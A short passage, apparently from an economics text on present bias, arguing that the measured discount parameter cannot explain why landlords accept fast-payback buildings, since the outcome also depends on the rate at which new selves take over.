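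Landlords are unlikely to turn down a building that pays for itself in under eight weeks, even though the model implies that some would. Either such owners can borrow, or the bias measured with small sums and dull tasks does not carry over to large business decisions, or the model exaggerates the effect of a brief present when the cost falls within it. The measured δ is not enough to identify the right explanation, because the trigger depends just as much on λ, the rate at which new selves take over, and experiments that compare today with next week provide little information about that rate.
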